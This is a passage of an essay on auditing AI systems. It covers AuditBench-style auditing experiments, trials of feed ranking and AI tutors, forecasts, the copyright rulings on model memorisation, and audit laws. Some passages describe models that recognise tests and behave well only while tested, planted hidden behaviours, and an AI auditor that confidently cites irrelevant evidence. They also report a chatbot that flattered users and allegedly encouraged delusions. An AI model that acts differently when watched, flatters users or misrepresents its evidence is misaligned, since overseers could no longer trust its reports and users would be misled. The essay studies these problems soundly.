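| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence contained 10.1 citations on average, compared with 3.9 for reports based on notes. A busy reader would have thought them better supported, but their claims were less related to the passage. The 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case averaged almost as many citations, 9.7. Of these, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In these 39, the auditor had understood the passage by reading it, then cited evidence about something else to support its conclusions. Only 3 warned that the evidence was weak.

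The auditor seems to have cited whatever was easy to read. It used 93% of the sparse autoencoder labels in the internal package, which are short phrases such as "transparency", but only 3% of the steering records. When the labels came from the wrong case, it used 96% of them. A label like "transparency" fits almost any law on AI, so it is easy to cite but provides almost no support.

We can learn more from this experiment about careless use of technical evidence than about its value. The auditor had to interpret a legal text, and the inner workings of a language model are at best indirect evidence of what a law requires. They would be more relevant in an audit of the model itself. The internal package also had six times as many entries as the notes, so its length may explain some of the extra citations and confusion. A stronger auditor might have noticed that the evidence didn't fit. Yoo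 did not test whether human readers would notice.

The package with both kinds of evidence produced slightly more useful reports than the others. Yoo thinks this is because notes on the text keep the auditor's attention on the passage, but this package was also the longest and most varied, which might also explain the result. A regulator could still copy the test that gives auditors evidence from the wrong case. If an auditor writes an equally confident report after the swap, the evidence wasn't supporting the report.

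### People who can see how a model works

The auditors described so far were all programs, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they ran four experiments with 3,800 participants who had no special training. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. Some believed the model used two features, and others believed it used eight. The researchers made all versions predict the same prices, so any difference between the groups came from what people saw.

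In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better by the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when the predictions were good.

The last two of the twelve apartments were unusual, and one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model overvalued such apartments. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it adds $300,000 for every bathroom. A third bathroom may be worth that much in a large apartment, but in a tiny one it takes up space that a buyer would rather use for a bedroom. People who saw the model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting these large errors than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with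 prices typical of the whole country, had the same result.

In the third and fourth experiments, the disadvantage disappeared when participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the disadvantage arose because the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of features. If they are right, an employer or hospital that shows staff how a model works could easily avoid this harm by marking the cases that differ from most of the training data and asking staff for their own judgement first.

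The participants were members of the public looking at a simple formula, and a trained auditor with weeks to study a model might do better. But people who use risk scores at work are often in a similar position, with many cases to decide and little time for each. People could also read Amsterdam's Smart Check model, and the city's team was too optimistic about it even with plenty of time.

### How far the experiments reach

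In most of these experiments, people had to add a step of reasoning to get from the internal evidence to an answer. Activations show which concepts a model represents, and weights show how much each input counts, but an auditor wants to know what will happen in a particular case. For Gemma's mistake, the missing step was the link between the names of the inputs and the wrong range. For the apartment, it was the judgement that nobody needs three bathrooms in so little space, which isn't in the model.

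More evidence also takes up attention, whether or not it comes from inside the model. In one AuditBench condition, the agent could read summaries of 50 test conversations, which are behavioural evidence. It succeeded in 30.9% of runs, fewer than with chat alone, and asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own. The experiments therefore show that an extra source can leave an auditor worse off, but not that internal evidence is especially distracting.

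Planted behaviours probably make internal tools look better than they are. Planting a behaviour through a short course of extra training tends to leave a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason such tools did well in earlier tests and failed in theirs. When behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often one ordinary detail of the prompt among many. However, behavioural evidence would be less reliable if a model recognised tests and behaved well during them, and none of these experiments compared internal tools with behavioural evidence in that situation.

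Weak auditors explain only part of the results. The auditing programs in AuditBench and Yoo's experiment were small, but CHIVE used some of the strongest models of its time as predictors, and they gained nothing. The largest model examined in AuditBench had 70 billion parameters, and those in CHIVE's test of tools had 8 and 27 billion. These experiments don't show whether the tools would work better or worse on the much larger models that most people use.

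Samuel Marks of Anthropic worked on three of the studies (AuditBench, the experiment with secrets and CHIVE), so they are less independent than they look. But Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, so its staff had little reason to want a negative result.

Better tools may give different results. CHIVE tested only tools that read activations, and the missing causes may be easier to find in the weights or in the connections between features. Other methods use access to a model without trying to explain it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Casper and colleagues had proposed further training as one use of white-box access. The new method has not yet been compared directly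 with the others.

The experiments also cover only part of what an auditor might know about a mechanism. They varied access to activations and weights, but none compared auditors who knew a model's training label or data with auditors who didn't. Liu and Yang, for example, told GPT-6 Astra in every run which outcome the model predicted, so their results don't show how much that helped. Yet the training label explained the bias in the health score, and a new reward signal was OpenAI's main clue to why ChatGPT flattered people. Researchers could test the value of such knowledge quite cheaply by giving two groups of auditors the same scores and patient records, telling only one group that the model predicts costs, and counting how many in each group find the bias.

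## Field trials and expert forecasts of effects on society

Even a correct audit does not establish how a system will affect people, which is the subject of the second and third of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers of evaluation. Researchers can measure these effects by giving the system to some people at random, much as the Los Angeles policing trial randomised patrol maps. Several teams have now run such trials on social media feeds and AI tutors. Feeds are the better test of how much it helps to know a system's mechanism, because one company has published much of the code that ranks its posts.

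### What the published ranking code shows

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

For each post the feed might show, a learned model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The feed then ranks the posts mainly by a weighted sum:

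score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

X chooses the weights it gives to likes and replies. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that in 2023 one reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that drew a reaction from the post's author was worth 150 likes.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, these two terms add up to 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. For an insulting post about the other political party, the chances are 4% and 2%, which gives 0.04 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.58. The insult ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. But the formula also gives a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", which pushes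 a post down. Someone who read only the formula could argue that it favours hostile posts or that it suppresses them.

Twitter published its algorithm's code without the trained models, so nobody outside the company could run the system and see which posts it promotes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that releasing the models or their training data would violate users' privacy. He considers the data much more important than the code, since two algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. The code also lacked the weights, because Twitter adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that Twitter had just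 raised the price of the data needed for an outside audit to $500,000 a year.

Twitter's code showed that the feed multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against concluding that these posts reached two to four times as many people. Reach also depends on how users react to a post and what the feed learns from their reactions, so only Twitter could know the real figure, and only if it had run an experiment.

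Later releases contained more code but left similar gaps. Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision back from the finished feed to its source. They found 13 places where running code depends on something X had not released. The models that score the posts are missing, and all 30 ranking weights are set to zero because the live system gets its values from elsewhere. The multiplier for subscribers no longer runs, but the ranking model still receives information about who subscribes, so it may still favour them. The release also contains code that the feed no longer uses, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check which parts run could have accused X of something it had stopped doing.

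In January 2026 X published a rewritten system for ranking posts, in which a model based on Grok, its own language model, predicts users' reactions. X (2026) states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the company withheld the weights "for security reasons" and published nothing about the training data. In May X added a miniature trained model, which lets outsiders run the whole process, but it may rank posts quite differently from the model that millions of people use.

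### Experiments on people's feeds

Researchers did not need the released code to form a hypothesis. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested theirs a month before Twitter published the code. They collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets of tweets, shown in random order.

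The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread. If the values follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. After reading the political tweets the algorithm selected, users felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. They were also less keen to see these tweets than the political tweets in the chronological list.

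Milli and colleagues had registered five predictions in advance, and four held. They knew that Twitter ranked tweets by expected engagement, and earlier studies had linked engagement to emotional and hostile posts. For the fifth prediction, they relied on the fact that platforms keep the algorithms that make users come back, and expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

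This experiment measured reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting changes in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people had to switch the algorithm on, and others had to switch it off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

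| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events.

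Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts would then keep appearing after a return to the chronological feed. This could explain why an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect, since it only switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it for years. However, only 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had been using the chronological feed, and people who seek it out may react differently to an algorithm, which could also explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

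Twitter's code was already public when this experiment began, but reading it would not have been enough to predict the result. The published formula counts likes and replies, not political positions. Bekavac and Mayer found a label for each post's political leaning in the 2025 code, but nothing in the released ranking or filtering uses it. A feed can favour one side without any rule about politics if that side's posts attract more of the reactions the formula rewards, so an auditor who read only the code might have wrongly concluded that the feed was neutral. An earlier study of outputs by Twitter's own researchers was a better guide. It found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

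The earlier study also would not have revealed that the effect lasts after the algorithm is removed. This persistence depends on feedback between the feed and its users, which Narayanan listed in 2023 among the things people most need to understand about such systems. He also wrote that understanding this feedback takes extensive research and experiments. In this case, researchers learned about the mechanism from the experiment, rather than predicting the result from the mechanism.

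Switching feeds did not change how people felt about the other party, but moving particular kinds of posts did in two other experiments. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four counted as polarising.

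For a week, one group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group. Afterwards its members rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1. Another group saw more of these posts than usual and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. According to Piccardi and colleagues, either change is comparable to about three years of the national trend in hostility between the parties. They also found that the polarising posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts. If that is generally true, ranking by engagement promotes hostility partly by promoting political posts in general, which is less direct than the insult in the worked example suggests.

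*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale, testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.32 minutes a day more on X. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

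This experiment also tested expert judgement, because the researchers and a panel of judges had picked the five rankings partly for their grounding in theory. Four were meant to reduce polarisation, but only one of these did so significantly on its own, by promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones. The fifth, which added news from credible outlets mainly to inform people, also reduced polarisation significantly. The remaining three may have had effects too small to detect, since the final survey drew only 3,739 responses.

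The effects on people were much smaller than the differences between the feeds. Milli and colleagues found that the anger expressed in tweets differed by 0.47 standard deviations, while six months of altered feeds changed polarisation by 0.03. These numbers measure different things, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, because they couldn't alter the mobile apps and because people might start writing different posts. Still, someone who judged the feeds only by their content would probably have expected a larger effect on readers.

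### The same kind of tutor in three settings

Schools provide a cleaner comparison, because very different classrooms have used similar products. Google tested its Gemini chatbot with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). For eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their lessons. In those lessons, the teacher introduced a topic, put students in pairs at a shared device with prepared questions, and led a discussion afterwards.

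Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but the outside firm it hired wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, a site with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy without an AI tutor has produced similar gains, so the tutor may have added little or nothing.

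The third trial covered 30 instructors at a US university. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.

The tutors' design can't explain the gap in results between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. Khan Academy also set up Khanmigo to coach students without giving them the answers. An evaluator who read sample conversations might have approved both tutors.

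The trials differed most in who started the conversation. In Sierra Leone, lessons consisted of talking to Gemini, and 69% of students in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours Google had asked for. In Tennessee, students had to turn to the tutor by themselves while they practised. Oreopoulos and Low report that 96% tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on a third of practice days. Students consulted it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and mostly sent it bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could learn a lot from the tool, but "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students were expected to spend an hour a week but spent between two and five minutes.

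The students also differed. In Sierra Leone, those who were already good at mathematics gained the most, and the benefit shrank by 0.195 for each standard deviation a student started below the average. By this estimate, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. That is close to the result in Tennessee, where the trial enrolled low-performing students. The match may be a coincidence, because the two trials used different tests and lasted for different periods, but it suggests that the teachers' role may not explain the whole gap. The teaching available without the tutor also matters, since qualified teachers are scarce in much of Sierra Leone.

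Low use can explain a small benefit, but not the lower grades at the university, because grades there should have stayed about the same if students had ignored the tutor. Perhaps some students used it for work they needed to practise themselves, or perhaps instructors changed their teaching because the tutor was there.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same tutor and vary only how schools use it. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* comes close, testing whether more structured support for ordinary Khan Academy software raises use and learning in 83 state boarding schools in India. It attributes the frequent failure of such software to timetables, technical hurdles and uncertain teachers rather than to the software itself.

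Google's staff had expected their tutor to be used much less than it was, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Google now calls the intervention "not a technological fix" and considers the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's. Knowing everything about Gemini's weights would not have helped anyone predict that teachers in Port Loko District would use the tutor for more hours than Google had requested.

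### Forecasting abilities and forecasting their use

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in the opposite direction in the best-known forecast about AI and a profession. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025). Radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average, 48% more than in 2015.

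Hinton had forecast both what software would be able to do and what hospitals would do with it. The first forecast was partly right, since some programs matched radiologists on tests of reading particular scans. For the second, he would have needed to know how much of a radiologist's day goes into other work, how well a program trained in one hospital performs in another, and who pays when it misses a tumour. His knowledge of neural networks did not help with most of these questions.

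Comparing many forecasts made in advance is a better test of technical experts' forecasting ability than pointing to a single famous mistake. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) makes this comparison, using predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022 from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions resolved by 2025.

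The AI specialists predicted AI's abilities better than the superforecasters did, though both groups expected too little progress. The superforecasters had put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on standard tests, and the superforecasters were again further off.

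Technical knowledge seems to help modestly with forecasts of capability. The comparison provides little evidence about forecasts of adoption or harm, because the AI questions that had resolved were mostly about test results. Finding out whether an AI has made schooling worse is harder than checking whether it has won a medal, because it takes a trial like the one at the university. Few forecasters have made numerical predictions that such a trial could check. The five predictions by Milli and colleagues are a rare example, and they drew on psychology as much as on computer science.

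Narayanan has since developed a general theory of why an AI system's capability is a poor guide to its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that before a new method has its full effect, it has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further. If they are right, someone who wants to foresee the effects of AI should study the places where it might be used, such as hospitals and schools, at least as closely as the models.

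Radiology and the tutors both fit this account well. Tennessee's schools had the technology but lacked the habits that would have made it useful. Even in Sierra Leone, where results came within eight weeks, Google had first trained the teachers and provided the devices.

The strongest reply is that many recent effects did not require institutions to change first. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached users within days. AI-generated text spread across the web in a few years because each writer could decide alone to use it. X began ranking its feed with a Grok-based model without asking its users. A better model can reach a company's whole existing audience as soon as the company installs it.

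AI can also do some of the slow work of adapting. Bekavac and Mayer note that auditing the code of a large feed had long been nearly infeasible. They did it with Anthropic's Claude models, which located definitions and traced references across hundreds of thousands of lines. If AI systems can also rewrite a hospital's software or prepare a teacher's lessons, adoption may be much faster than it was with electric motors. This possibility is worth taking seriously partly because AI won a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad after people who judged it by its past pace had given it almost no chance of doing so.

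Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a technology can reach many people without changing their lives, and the experiments on feeds partly support them. X's algorithm reached its users at once, but seven weeks of it shifted their opinions by 0.12 standard deviations and did not change their party loyalty. But an average can hide severe harm to a few people, as it may have done with the flattering chatbot, and they would not be helped by the average changing slowly. How fast an effect arrives seems to depend on how many people must first change what they do. A feed needs changes from one company's engineers, while an AI tutor needs every teacher who uses it to plan lessons around it.

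## Court rulings and audit laws

Judges have to rule on the evidence the parties bring, often long before anyone has run a field trial. In November 2025 two courts decided, a week apart, whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. The decisive evidence did not come from reading the model's weights in either case, even though the question seems to require looking inside the model.

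### How a model memorises a text

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. The probability that it writes a particular passage of n words is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct word:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage has 100 words and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 20%. The probability of the whole passage is the product of these, about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the model will almost certainly never write it. If training has raised each probability to 99%, the product is about 37%, and the model will write the passage word for word in more than one attempt out of three. Researchers call this memorisation. They often measure it by perplexity, which is P^(−1/n), where P is the product and n is the number of words. In the example, perplexity falls from 5 to about 1.01. A value so close to 1 on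 a long and original text is a strong sign that the model has memorised it.

Repetition seems to be the main cause of memorisation. Unrelated training examples pull the weights in different directions, but a thousand copies of one song lyric all pull them the same way. Developers can also cause memorisation by training on the same data too many times. A network can use most of its weights for general patterns and still memorise some individual items.

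To test for memorisation, a researcher asks the model for a text and compares the answer with the original. This works best if the researcher knows the text was in the training data and leaves it out of the prompt.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known lyrics, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers tested ChatGPT. They asked for a song's lyrics by title, and then for the chorus and the first two verses. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots, based on GPT-4o, that they had told to act as experts on lyrics. The models did not search the web, so they could not have been copying the words from a website. The answers contained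 mistakes, but the songs were clearly recognisable. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on these lyrics.

OpenAI argued that nobody could point to a part of the model that held a lyric. It said the weights reflect relations between words across all the training data, and the probability of a particular sequence arises only when someone enters a prompt. It also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, it gave the model 13 small puzzles, such as six times six, whose combined solutions made lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this demonstration supported GEMA, whose lawyers had needed little more than a song's title to get the lyrics. They also ruled out chance, because the lyrics are too long and complex.

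LG München I did not decide how memorisation works in detail. EU law protects authors against copying "in any form", and an MP3 file is a copy of a recording even though it leaves out much of the sound. So GEMA did not have to show which weights held which song. OpenAI also relied on an exception that lets people copy works to extract information such as patterns and trends. The judges held that this exception covers copies made to assemble training data, but not whole lyrics that remain in the finished model.

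GEMA therefore won with black-box access and the undisputed fact that the lyrics were in the training data. If OpenAI had denied using them, GEMA could have tried to measure the model's perplexity on the lyrics, which requires its word probabilities but doesn't require examining its weights.

Because the court found copies of the lyrics in the model's weights, OpenAI can't comply just by filtering the chatbot's output, which would leave those copies in place. It would need a licence or a model without the songs. The judges refused the company a six-month grace period, partly because it could have trained a new model in the year since GEMA's warning letter.

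### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of using millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped most of its case by the end of the trial, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty also did not claim that the model stored any of its photographs.

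The remaining copyright claim was about imports. English law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making the model there would have done so, because training requires copying the pictures onto the developer's computers. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that something intangible can be an "article". But she held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, as a memory chip does while it holds pirated data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copy of the pictures.

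One expert compared the model's weights, which take up 3.44 gigabytes, with a dataset used in the training, which takes up about 220 terabytes, or about 64,000 times as much. The weights therefore can't hold all the pictures, but the comparison doesn't rule out that they hold a few hundred. Experts on both sides agreed that the model can produce nearly identical copies of training images, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's.

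Getty did win part of its trade mark claim, because some versions of the model had output pictures with its watermarks. A watermark appears on a huge number of otherwise different photographs, so many training examples reinforce the pattern.

### How far the two rulings conflict

*German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, overstates the conflict when it describes a later Munich ruling as directly contradicting the English one. The German judges had recognisable lyrics in front of them, while the English judge had no memorised photograph, and the claimant didn't allege that there was one. GEMA also chose famous songs, whose lyrics are likely to appear on many websites, whereas most of an agency's photographs are probably repeated far less often. Its success with nine hits is little evidence of how many less popular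 songs the models contain.

Another part of the difference comes from the statutes, since the English claim depended on a rule about imports. But the judges also seem to disagree about what a copy is. Smith described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns. The Munich judges accepted that description for the sake of argument and held that such a product can still be a copy if the work can be extracted from it. If Getty had extracted ten of its photographs from the model, an English court would have had to decide whether that made the weights a copy, and no further experiment could settle that question.

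The Munich court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a music generator. Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs in the case. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model and rejected the American defence of fair use. The judgment was not yet enforceable, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

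Both 2025 rulings have gone to appeal. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes the appeal in the OpenAI case, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's case before the Court of Appeal. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. If the court agrees, publishers who sue over a chatbot's answers may not need to prove what the model's weights contain.

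### The explanation a rejected customer can demand

Copyright holders can test a model as often as they like, but someone harmed by a credit score usually sees only one result. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient in an automated assessment. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

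The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

That is a counterfactual test, like those the journalists ran on Rotterdam's welfare model. Suppose a customer with an income of €1,900 a month fails but would pass with €2,200. The company can find this out by running the model twice, even if the model is too complicated for anyone to read. The customer learns something she can check and perhaps correct.

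But a company can choose which change to report. If moving to another postcode would also have let her pass, the company has an obvious reason to mention only her income. Under the ruling she can learn why she failed, which O'Neil's statistics can't show, but she can't tell from her own case whether the model treats women worse than men. She would still need those statistics to prove discrimination against a group.

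If the company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. So officials may see much more of the information than she does.

### New York's selection rates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires no explanation of how a hiring tool works. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the same impact ratio that the US guidelines use, for each sex and each racial or ethnic group as well as for combinations of the two. If a tool selects 30% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants, and no group does better,

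impact ratio = 30% / 40% = 0.75

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, which is below the guidelines' threshold of 0.8, and continue to use the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a disparity. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, it interviews about 11.7% of the first group and 8.3% of the second, a ratio of about 0.7. The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers, which can conceal disparities in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

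The auditor needs records of applicants and results, which is a narrow form of outside-the-box access. The law does not require access to weights or training data, and the public sees only the summary.

There is little evidence that employers comply with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among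 the same companies. Neither study measured whether hiring had become fairer, so even the law's simple arithmetic remains untested as a way to reduce discrimination.

### Powers to open the model

European regulators can demand much more. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities access to the documentation and the training and testing data of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the rules and checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Starting with records and turning to the code last is closer to O'Neil's practice than to her critics' proposals.

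The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so its access can range from black-box to white-box. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they prevent harm. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in decisions about them.

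The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has been in use for longer. It lets the Commission order the largest platforms to explain their algorithms and give access to them, and it lets approved researchers request data for studies of risks to society. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and for access to some of its technical interfaces. These could fill gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in X's published code, such as the missing ranking weights. But the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its misleading blue badges, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstacles to researchers, all of which investigators could establish without knowing how X ranks posts.

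The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors all relevant data. In Illinois, SB 315, signed in July 2026, similarly requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have yearly independent audits from 2028. To compare what a developer does with what it has promised, an auditor needs at least internal documents and test results, which is outside-the-box access. How much auditors can find out beyond what the developer already knows will probably depend on whether they also examine the models themselves. No audits under the law have taken place yet. Casper and colleagues' warning about auditors who depend on a client for the next contract applies whenever the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

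Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states can try to prove most of these allegations from conversations and the company's public statements. They would need evidence about the design, such as which answers OpenAI rewarded in training and what its own tests found, mainly to show that the company could have foreseen or prevented the harm.

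## How evaluators of advanced models combine the two approaches

An auditor who tests a simple scoring model can assume that it treats an invented applicant like a real one. Evaluators can't assume this of the most advanced language models, which can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. How developers train these models can also change what a good result means. Evaluators have therefore begun to check test results against the models' internal activations and training records.

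### When a model recognises a test

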